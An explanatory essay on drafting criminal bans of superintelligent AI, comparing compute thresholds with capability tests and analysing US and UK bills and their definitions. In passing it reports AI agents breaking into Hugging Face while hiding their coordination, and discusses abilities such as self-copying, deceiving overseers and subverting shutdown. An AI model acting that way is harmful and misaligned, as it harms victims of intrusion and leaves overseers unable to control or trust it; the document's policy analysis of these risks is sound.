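# Writing a Ban on AI Capabilities into Law

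## What is a capability ban, and how does it differ from a limit on computing power?

A capability ban is a law that prohibits AI systems with a particular ability, such as outperforming people at most mental work, which is called artificial superintelligence (ASI), or running working copies of themselves on new machines without human help. Regulators have mostly set compute thresholds instead, which are legal cutoffs based on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, such as 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills in the United States and the United Kingdom sought to ban ASI in September 2026.

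Capability bans and limits on computing power both target frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI models. Much of the difference between them is timing. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing power a model will need, but learns what the model can do only once there is a model to test.

### How developers make a frontier model

Programmers write out what ordinary software should do. A frontier model is instead a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into six stages, from collecting data to updating the product after release. Most of a model's abilities take shape during pre-training, post-training and system integration.

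Pre-training generally uses the most computing power. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model. With text, the model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce any error. The run lasts weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet adapted for any particular use.

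Post-training refines the base model. Developers train it further on selected examples, such as radiological images, and apply reinforcement learning, which gives outputs positive or negative feedback and adjusts the model's weights to favour those that score well. The feedback may come from human judges or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works. Developers typically alternate between this training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

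Developers then build a system around the model. They may connect it to the web, give it memory and other tools, and add scaffolding, which is software that lets the model plan and work through a long task step by step. These additions change what the system can do without changing the model's weights, and developers can keep making them long after training ends.

Developers do not write abilities into a model by hand. They can steer training, for instance by rewarding solved mathematics problems, and will usually get a model that is better at mathematics, but they have to measure how much better it is and what else improved. The weights contain no readable list of skills, and new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. So developers run capability evaluations, in which they give the model a set of tasks and see which it can do.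 Results before release still do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will turn out to be, a problem the report calls the "evaluation gap".

### What a training operation is

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, work out the total for a single chip. Nvidia's A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, so a week of work (604,800 seconds) comes to about 1.9 × 10^20. For a whole training run the sum is

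total operations = number of chips × operations per second × seconds

To reach 10^26 with A100s, a developer would need about 530,000 chip-weeks, or 50,000 chips working flat out for between ten and eleven weeks. (Real chips fall short of their top speed, and newer ones are a good deal faster than the A100, so this gives only the scale.)

Limits on computing power appeal to legislators largely because developers budget for it well ahead. Heim and Koessler add that an outsider, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check the total used without learning the developer's secrets. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a threshold of 10^26 operations above which developers had to notify the government.

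Crossing either threshold brings duties to notify the authorities, test the model and secure its weights against theft, but the model remains legal. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly as a first filter for selecting models for closer scrutiny. A legislature could turn the same threshold into a prohibition by outlawing any training run above it. That kind of limit on computing power is the alternative to a capability ban.

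### The parts of a criminal prohibition

Britain's drink-driving law, the Road Traffic Act 1988, is a simple example of the usual parts of a criminal law. The Act defines its terms, including the "prescribed limit" of alcohol, and forbids driving above that limit on a road or in a public place. Prosecutors can use breath, blood and urine samples as evidence, and must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt. The penalty can be prison, a fine and the loss of a licence.

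Most serious crimes also have a mental element, meaning the accused must have intended the act, known the relevant facts or consciously disregarded a risk. Drink-driving is unusual in having almost none, so a driver over the limit is guilty even if they believed that two glasses were safe.

The Act contains two offences. One is driving with more than the prescribed limit of alcohol in the body, however well the person drove. The other is driving while unfit through drink or drugs, which means that the person's ability to drive properly is impaired. A machine can measure whether a driver is over the alcohol limit, but the limit is only a proxy for the danger. The unfitness offence concerns the danger itself, and the prosecutor has to prove impairment to a court with evidence about the particular driver. A compute threshold works like the alcohol limit, and a capability ban works like the unfitness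 offence.

In a capability ban, the defined term would be something like "superintelligence", the conduct would be developing or releasing such a system, and the proof would come largely from capability evaluations. The comparison with driving is weaker here because a driver is unfit at the moment of driving, whereas a developer trains a model for months, and for most of that time the model does not yet have the capability that would make the training criminal. A legislature can punish possession or use of the finished model, but then the law applies only after the dangerous system exists. Or it can punish a developer who went ahead knowing that the model might gain the banned capability. The case then depends almost entirely on the mental element, meaning what the developer expected and how good the grounds were for expecting it.

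### Why a limit on compute leaks

A compute threshold avoids these problems, but setting a low one is not enough, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computing power.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and related that scale to training compute:

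capability = k × log(operations) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from extra computing, and b reflects the quality of the training methods. The estimates of k come from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the members of each family share one training recipe. With k fixed, b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The average k was 0.168, so the number of operations needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

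At that rate, a result that needs 10^26 operations now will need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, and the second figure is well under the European threshold. A fixed limit on computing power would therefore allow results each year that needed six times as much computing the year before.

The sixfold figure is soft, though. The three LLaMA families gave central estimates of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 (no improvement at all) to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the family behind the highest numbers but found no strong reason to leave it out. An earlier estimate, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adopts, was about threefold. The choice of rate matters a good deal to anyone drafting a law:

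| Yearly fall in operations needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (low end, Ho and colleagues) | 10^26 | 10^26 | Never |
| 3 times (earlier estimate) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times (central estimate, Ho and colleagues) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 50 times (high end, Ho and colleagues) | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

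The low end looks hard to believe after a disclosure in December 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The figure covers both pre-training and post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have exceeded 10^26. A threshold of 10^26 operations may therefore still catch the strongest systems, but it misses many that are close behind.

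The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss capable models if used on its own. He added that reliance on it had left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into a platform for sharing models, outside the rules. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. The company has an interest in how the state measures its products, but by McCandlish's account the lower threshold would probably cover more of Anthropic's own models than of most rivals'. On the sixfold estimate, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for about fifteen months of progress, after which the legislature would have to cut it again.

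Under a compute limit, capability can rise through training done after pre-training, as well as through more efficient pre-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The article attributes gains of this kind to reinforcement learning. Anthropic did not run all the tests behind the index in the same way, so small gaps mean little. A threshold that counts only pre-training would treat the three models as nearly equal.

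Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 counting only the compute used in pre-training, because later training usually added only around 1% to the total. But they also cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. A recital to the EU's AI Act takes the opposite approach and includes the compute used in later training. This makes the count more complete, but a step that uses little compute barely changes the total, even if it greatly improves the model.

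A developer can also do the computing later, when people use the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below the threshold might in this way become as powerful as models above it. The main obstacle when the paper appeared was that many techniques stopped helping after a point, though laboratories were already pushing that point back. One remedy it proposes is to set two thresholds, at 10^26 operations for any model and at perhaps 10^24 for models whose post-training equips them to use the extra computing. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, opens another gap because the small model gains abilities that were developed with someone else's computing.

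A capability ban applies to a model because of what it can do, however it was built. A law against models that can copy themselves without human help would cover such a model whether the developer needed 10^26 operations or a hundredth of that. The drawback is that nobody can measure a model's abilities before it is trained. Heim and Koessler accept that capabilities track risk better than compute does, but they reject capability evaluations as a first filter because they are much harder to carry out and come too late. They propose using compute to select which models go on to have their capabilities tested.

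### From red lines to bills

The idea of banning AI abilities is older than the bills. In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on the risks of advanced AI. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that should not happen, but the lines restrict different things, which matters for law. Three say that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other lines. The line on power-seeking covers what a system actually does, and the line on weapons of mass destruction covers how much it helps people design them. A model able to copy itself without human approval and help would therefore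 breach the line on copying even if it had never done so, while a model able to seek power would breach the line on power-seeking only if it did so.

The scientists knew that no one could yet apply these lines as rules. They called for methods to make the lines testable before there was a serious risk of crossing them, and they placed the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross them. On the second day of the meeting, they took the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who received it enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Later in 2024, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* went further by proposing that developers be required to make this case to their own country's authorities.

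The Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, targets a general level of ability rather than a list of separate abilities. Its single sentence, quoted in the institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, asks for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is a broad consensus among scientists that the work will be safe and controllable, along with "strong public buy-in". The unusual coalition of signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). A later newsletter from the institute reported almost 65,000 signatures.

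That sentence does not define superintelligence or specify who would judge whether the consensus exists. It also has no mental element (such as intent or knowledge), no method of proof and no penalty, which is normal for a public appeal. The legislators who took up the cause less than a year later had to turn the appeal into statutory language.

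## What would the bills introduced so far prohibit?

Two bills would ban superintelligence outright. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September. Neither bill looks likely to become law soon.

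Both bills also restrict precursors, meaning things short of superintelligence that could lead to it. These rules get less attention than the ban on superintelligence itself, but they would probably affect developers first.

### The American definition

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September, almost three weeks before they introduced it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary for that announcement, gave two tests for artificial superintelligence, and a system that met either would count.

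One test covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The other covers a system capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. A system that was very good at hacking and persuasion but poor at most other work might meet only the second test.

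The words "can easily be modified" make the comparison much broader, because developers can add tools and scaffolding to a finished model. A model that falls below the threshold on its own might still count if a simple addition would raise it above the threshold.

The bill's comparison with people had narrowed by the time the sponsors introduced it. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The Associated Press report *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (ABC News, 2026) likewise refers to a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". The power test became slightly broader, covering the destruction of humanity as well as its disempowerment.

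| | Level required | How widely | Power test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September | Match or exceed humans | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | Disempowerment of humanity |
| Bill, 23 September, as Stan describes it | Exceed humans | Most domains or tasks | Destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

Suppose mental work came in 100 kinds, and a system equalled people at all of them and beat them at 40. The summary's wording would ban that system. Under the introduced bill's wording, it would not count as superintelligence until it beat people at 51. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), people generally use "superintelligence" for AI that goes beyond artificial general intelligence, which would equal human reasoning. The summary's wording would have banned both, but the introduced bill's wording would not ban systems that only equal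 people.

The sponsors had still not settled the point on 3 September. A press release that day from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the target as systems that "surpass human intelligence" and does not mention systems that match it. It also includes systems able to subvert shutdown commands in the ban. Under the summary, a new federal agency would instead ensure that dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown, are removed, which implies that a developer could keep the rest of the system.

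The bill's ban is permanent, whereas the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence set conditions for lifting its prohibition. The bill also goes further than AI companies' promises, although its sponsors present it as a way of holding the companies to their word. The sponsors' press release quotes Meta's statement that it would "stop development", and OpenAI's that it would "halt further development", if a technology advanced beyond the company's ability to operate it safely. Those promises would let a company resume development once its safeguards were good enough, while a developer subject to the bill would have to persuade Congress to change the law, however good its safeguards were.

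### The precursor characteristics

The bill's reach depends heavily on a second defined term, "superintelligence precursor characteristic", whose wording Del Schlangen quotes in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The term covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. The bill would bar any person from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them.

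The AI capabilities the bills would prohibit include automating AI research and development, or the ability to "greatly accelerate" it, and bypassing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

Several of these resemble the red lines that scientists set in Beijing in 2024, which are narrower. The Beijing red lines exempt self-improvement with human approval and help, and they count deception only if it is consistent and aimed at designers or regulators. Roll Call describes the American precursor as referring simply to deceiving humans, and wording that broad would also cover a model that bluffs at poker.

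The list of banned acts is also broad. It includes both internal and external deployment, so a company could not avoid the ban by keeping a model for its own researchers. The ban on possession would, on its face, apply to anyone who had downloaded such a model's weights, and the ban on funding would apply to investors.

Any system that beat people at most mental work would almost certainly be able to speed up AI research or deceive someone, so the precursor list would cover it well before anyone had to decide whether it was superintelligent. The definition of superintelligence might hardly matter to a prosecutor, and most of the argument in court would be about the six precursor characteristics.

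Schlangen argues that the list already covers models in use. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said in a press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. People could argue about whether a given speed-up in research is "great", but Schlangen notes that "automate" has no such qualifier.

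The objection is strong because it rests on the sponsors' own view of current systems, although a press release is not evidence of what any particular model can do, and a court would start from the text of the law. If today's leading models are already illegal to possess, the bill's pause and licensing rules would have little effect, since most models advanced enough to need a licence would be unlawful anyway. The summary suggests one way to resolve this, which is for the new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A company might then be able to keep a model by removing the listed traits.

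### The pause, the charter and the penalties

Stan reports that the bill would also pause work on advanced AI systems, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. The European Union uses the same compute threshold, but only to impose duties. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke warmly of the medical breakthroughs AI might bring.

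The pause would begin immediately and have no fixed end date. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and Congress could do so by refusing to fund them. The pause, which its sponsors call temporary, could therefore last for years without a vote to extend it.

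After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, in effect a licence to operate. Roll Call reports that companies would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, with advice from a board of experts, and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

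The bill therefore regulates models by both computing power and capability. The pause would not cover a model trained with 10^24 operations, but its developer would still be breaking the law if the model showed a precursor characteristic. A model trained with 10^26 operations would fall under the pause even if it could do nothing on the precursor list. As training methods improve and the same ability takes less computing power, the bill would rely more on the precursor list.

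Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors' summary compares with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. According to the summary, both penalties would also apply to attempts to violate or circumvent the rules. Reason reports that reckless violations would count as well as intentional ones.

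The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use tools such as export controls to stop others from building it. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory US pause without such an agreement.

### The British bill

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against developing superintelligence, drafted the bill that Sobel presented. The clause numbers here come from a May 2026 draft, and the version presented in September may differ.

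Clause 3 defines superintelligence by the threat a system poses to the authorities of the state, rather than by how well it does ordinary work. This is close to the power test in the American bill. Under this kind of definition, a system could outperform every chemist and economist in the country and remain legal, as long as it did not threaten those authorities.

Presenting the bill, Sobel told MPs that "we need to take back control". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Sobel described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", able to seize critical infrastructure and run influence operations.

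Clauses 4 to 6 of the British draft cover three kinds of precursor: skills, resources and research aims. The American characteristics are all traits of a system, so they apply only once a system exists. A developer has resources and research aims before training starts, so the British draft could apply before there is a model to test, which is when a pure capability ban is hardest to apply. A research aim would be difficult to prove because it is partly a matter of intent, which a prosecutor would have to establish from documents and testimony. Separate clauses deal with fault (7, 8 and 22) and with the precautions that developers must take (13).

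The maximum penalty is life imprisonment, compared with 20 years in the American bill. Clause 20 of the May draft mistakenly refers to an offence in clause 13(7), when the offence is in clause 13(9). Parliament could easily correct this, but would need to do so before anyone was tried under the law.

Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported on 15 September that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. A bill from an individual MP rarely passes without the government's help, so this one probably won't pass for now. Ministers had not agreed on an alternative either. In October, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks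 they should address.

### American proposals without a permanent ban

Other members of Congress have made proposals that draw on the idea of superintelligence, or the worry behind it, but would not permanently prohibit anything. The earliest is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would require the Secretary of Energy to set up a programme for evaluating advanced AI.

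Legisletter's *S. 2938* paraphrases the bill's definition of superintelligence as a system that can operate on its own for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify itself to get around human control. The comparison with human cognition is close to the one Sanders and Casar announced a year later. But S. 2938 adds two other conditions, so a system that only answered questions would not qualify, however good its answers were.

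The definition matters much less in S. 2938, because the bill would require the programme to assess these systems and does not ban them permanently. An overly broad definition would put some developers through unnecessary tests under S. 2938, but could lead to a prison sentence under the Sanders-Casar bill.

Three later proposals also rely on a regulator. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create one inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

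| Proposal | Main backer | What it would add | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | A federal evaluation programme | Sent to committee in September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | A regulator, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised proposal, not law |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Proposal, not law |
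| SAFE AI Act | One Republican among its backers | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a capability limit, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A court could apply a licensing rule like the one in the MONITOR Act much more easily than a capability ban. A prosecutor or regulator would need to show that the company released an advanced model without approval, which is a matter of record. Officials would still have to make the hard judgement about what the model can do, but they would make it before release, with access to the model. A mistaken refusal could delay a product or keep it off the market, but developers would not have to guess whether a model is legal and risk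 prison if they are wrong.

State governments have also moved to regulate AI. In the week before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced a plan to regulate AI. The Associated Press linked this activity to the 2028 presidential race.

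### Supporters, opponents and prospects in Congress

Some of the American ban's supporters work for the companies it would restrain. The Associated Press quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Speaking personally, Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. These statements don't show how widely their colleagues share the worry.

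The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed the bill on the day it was announced. Its president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would deprive Americans of medical breakthroughs, productivity and lower prices (ITIF, 2026). Castro was responding to an outline; Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors had not yet released the full text. His argument applies more to the pause and the precursor list than to superintelligence itself, since the benefits he describes may not require a system that beats people at most things.

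The Alliance for Secure AI's reaction may worry the sponsors more, because the group shares their concern. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable and verifiable agreement on AI. Trump has resisted calls for more government oversight and told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

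The Senate version of the ban is S. 5493. The Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Time is also short, because any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce both the ban and S. 2938.

Casar is already considering a smaller bill that would ban recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems. In November, Reason reports, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X, a day after METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution to the research. Casar then told an interviewer that this "skinny bill" would be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes. Asked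 how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

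## Can "superintelligence" be defined in words that a court could apply?

People use "superintelligence" for such different things that a court could not rely on its ordinary meaning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the word in a 2014 book, meant an intellect that far exceeds human performance in virtually every field. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* calls it a "nebulous term" that technology companies have since taken up for marketing. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 that the way to avoid its dangers is to "distribute it widely". Roll Call reports that President Trump wants to use the word for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. An executive order in September told federal agencies to do so but did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained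 in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

A statute therefore has to define "superintelligence" itself. A comparative definition compares the system with people, for example by covering any system that outperforms them at most mental work. A power-based definition names something the system could do, such as disempowering humanity or neutralising the police. The American bill uses both kinds. The British draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, uses only a power-based definition.

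Suppose prosecutors claimed that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models of late 2026, was superintelligence and charged Anthropic with building it. The American bill's precursor list would give them an easier case. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in early 2025, the best model scored 8%.

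The prosecution would also want to use *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026), which reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. That is another company's model, so an expert witness would have to repeat the test on Fable 5.2. Assume that Fable 5.2 did equally well.

### Better than which people?

The reported American wordings do not specify which humans the system has to beat. The standard could be a typical adult, a qualified professional or the best person alive, and whether Fable 5.2 counts as superintelligent depends on which is chosen.

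Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that Humanity's Last Exam covered 20 subjects equally, and that a good specialist would score 90% in their own subject and 5% in each of the others. That person's total would be

(90 + 19 × 5) / 20 = 9.25%

A panel of 20 such specialists, each answering only the questions in their own subject, would score 90%. Fable 5.2's 74.2% is eight times the individual's score but well short of the panel's. The 90% and 5% figures are invented, but the pattern should hold for any realistic figures, because few people know more than one or two subjects at that level.

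The prosecutor would argue, plausibly, that "human" means an individual human being, and that no individual comes close to 74.2%. The defence would argue, also plausibly, that "human cognitive performance" means what humans can do collectively, and that by this measure humans still do better.

TheoPhysEval tests models on expert-level physics problems. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and most adults could not start it. Several answers that the graders first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions. This would give a prosecutor very strong evidence that a model exceeds experts. The defence would answer that the problems were well defined and chosen by somebody else, and that choosing a worthwhile problem is a large part of a physicist's job.

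A legislature could at least specify which human an AI should be compared with. British law already does this for dangerous driving, which the Road Traffic Act defines as driving that falls far below the standard of "a competent and careful driver", where the danger would be obvious to such a driver. The comparison is not with a racing champion, or with the average driver if average driving is poor. A superintelligence law could similarly specify a competent professional in the relevant field. But while most jurors have a fair idea of what careful driving looks like, they would need witnesses to tell them what a competent topologist can do.

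### What counts as "most"

Stan describes the introduced bill as covering a system that beats people in "most domains or tasks", but counting domains can give the opposite result from counting tasks. If mental work consisted of five domains, with 60 tasks in mathematics and 10 in each of the other four, a system that beat people at every mathematical task and nothing else would win most tasks (60 of 100) but only one domain. A system that beat people at six tasks in each of three smaller domains would win most domains (three of five) but only 18 tasks. If "or" lets the prosecution choose which to count, both systems are superintelligent under this definition.

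There is no agreed list of domains. In a case over Fable 5.2, the prosecution would favour a list heavy in mathematics, programming and academic knowledge, which have good tests that models do well on. The defence would add work that is hard to test, such as calming a frightened patient, running a school or judging whether a business partner is honest.

Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a post on a personal blog, argues that no current model meets the definition because the best language models still fail tasks that a competent intern can handle. Ganglani wrote the post in October, before Fable 5.2 came out. Even if the best models still fail such tasks, one could meet the definition, which requires a system to outperform people only at "most" tasks. A system could do worse than people at 49 of every 100 tasks, including some that an intern would find easy, and still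 be legally superintelligent.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* makes the more basic objection that nobody can measure intelligence objectively or compare it between machines and people. On this view, calling something intelligent is a subjective judgement, closer to calling it beautiful. The objection would defeat a law against systems "more intelligent" than people, and Sanders came close to proposing one when he described superintelligence, in a post that Axios quoted, as "an artificial mind smarter than any human". The bill's reported wording is better because it refers to performance, and an observer can often tell who did a task better. But someone still has to decide which tasks to include and how much weight to give each, and those choices are subjective.

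### Tools, cost and teams

Fable 5.2 had tools when it took the exam. The defence would want the humans to have the same tools, and might also argue that because people now use AI models at work, a fair comparison would give the humans Fable 5.2 too. If a court accepted that, the human standard would rise with every new model, and hardly any system could ever exceed it. A drafter would need to specify people working without AI, though that describes professionals less and less well.

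Speed and price matter too. GPT-6 Astra's calculations cost under $3 each on average, while each could take a world expert up to a day. If "exceed" refers only to the quality of the answer, the model and a careful expert with a day to spare may be about level. If it also covers speed and price, the model is far ahead. But a definition that counted speed alone would treat a lot of ordinary software as superhuman at particular tasks, since even a pocket calculator does arithmetic faster than any human.

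A court would also have to decide what counts as one "system". Axios reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and tried to hide their coordination. A prosecutor would treat them as one system, because one company ran them and they worked together. The defence would count a thousand systems, or insist on comparing them with a thousand people. ControlAI's draft defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, which fits both a single agent and a thousand agents together. It also matters who combined the agents, because Anthropic might sell access to a lawful model and a customer might run many copies of it together in a way that breaks the ban.

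### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September also covered any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the banned abilities. Stan's account of the bill they introduced later that month does not include the phrase, but any capability ban will probably need something like it. Otherwise, a developer could release a model with one part missing and leave customers to add it.

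The gap can be small, as it is between Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biomedical research, and Anthropic offers Mythos to approved organisations in those fields. Removing a safeguard is easy for Anthropic, which holds the weights, but may be very hard for a customer who can only send the model questions. The word "easily" therefore means little unless the law specifies who would modify the model and with what budget.

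"Modified" has no clear limit either. Adding tools or scaffolding modifies a system, but so does another month of training, and a wide enough reading would count every model's successor as a modified version of it. The defence would ask the court to count only changes that leave the weights unchanged, and the prosecution would reply that a few hours of cheap extra training can matter more than any tool.

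American gun law used a similar phrase. A commenter on *The problem with defining an AGI ban by outcome* (2025), an essay that a lawyer posted on LessWrong, points to the old federal ban on assault weapons. It covered magazines that held more than ten rounds, or that someone could "readily" restore or convert to do so. An armourer could convert a magazine and show the jury how many rounds it held. If the charge against Fable 5.2 were true, an expert who tried to prove it in the same way would be building a superintelligence, and would need an exemption from the law to do it.

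### Does the ban cover human-level AI?

The words "match or exceed" in the September summary would have banned human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), as well as superintelligence. The difference already mattered in practice. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios. A prosecutor relying on the summary's wording would have cited that remark as evidence. The defence would have called it salesmanship and argued that Brockman's definition of AGI need not match the statute's.

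One argument for the broader wording is that a system that only equals a skilled person at each task can still run as thousands of copies, all day, for very little money. As a workforce, it may far outperform humans even if no single answer is better than a skilled person's. Another commenter on the LessWrong essay argues for starting with a definition that is deliberately too broad and narrowing it as understanding improves, because nobody knows at what point systems become dangerous and waiting for a precise definition uses up time. That seems reasonable for a licensing scheme but is harder to defend in a criminal law, where developers could go to prison for conduct that the legislature later decides was harmless.

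Some supporters of a ban define superintelligence much more narrowly. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, former British defence secretary Des Browne describes systems "vastly more capable than humans across every domain" and able to evade human control. Fable 5.2 would fall outside this definition, since a system is excluded if people can still compete with it in even one domain. A developer could also keep a far more dangerous system outside the definition by deliberately leaving it bad at one thing, such as poetry.

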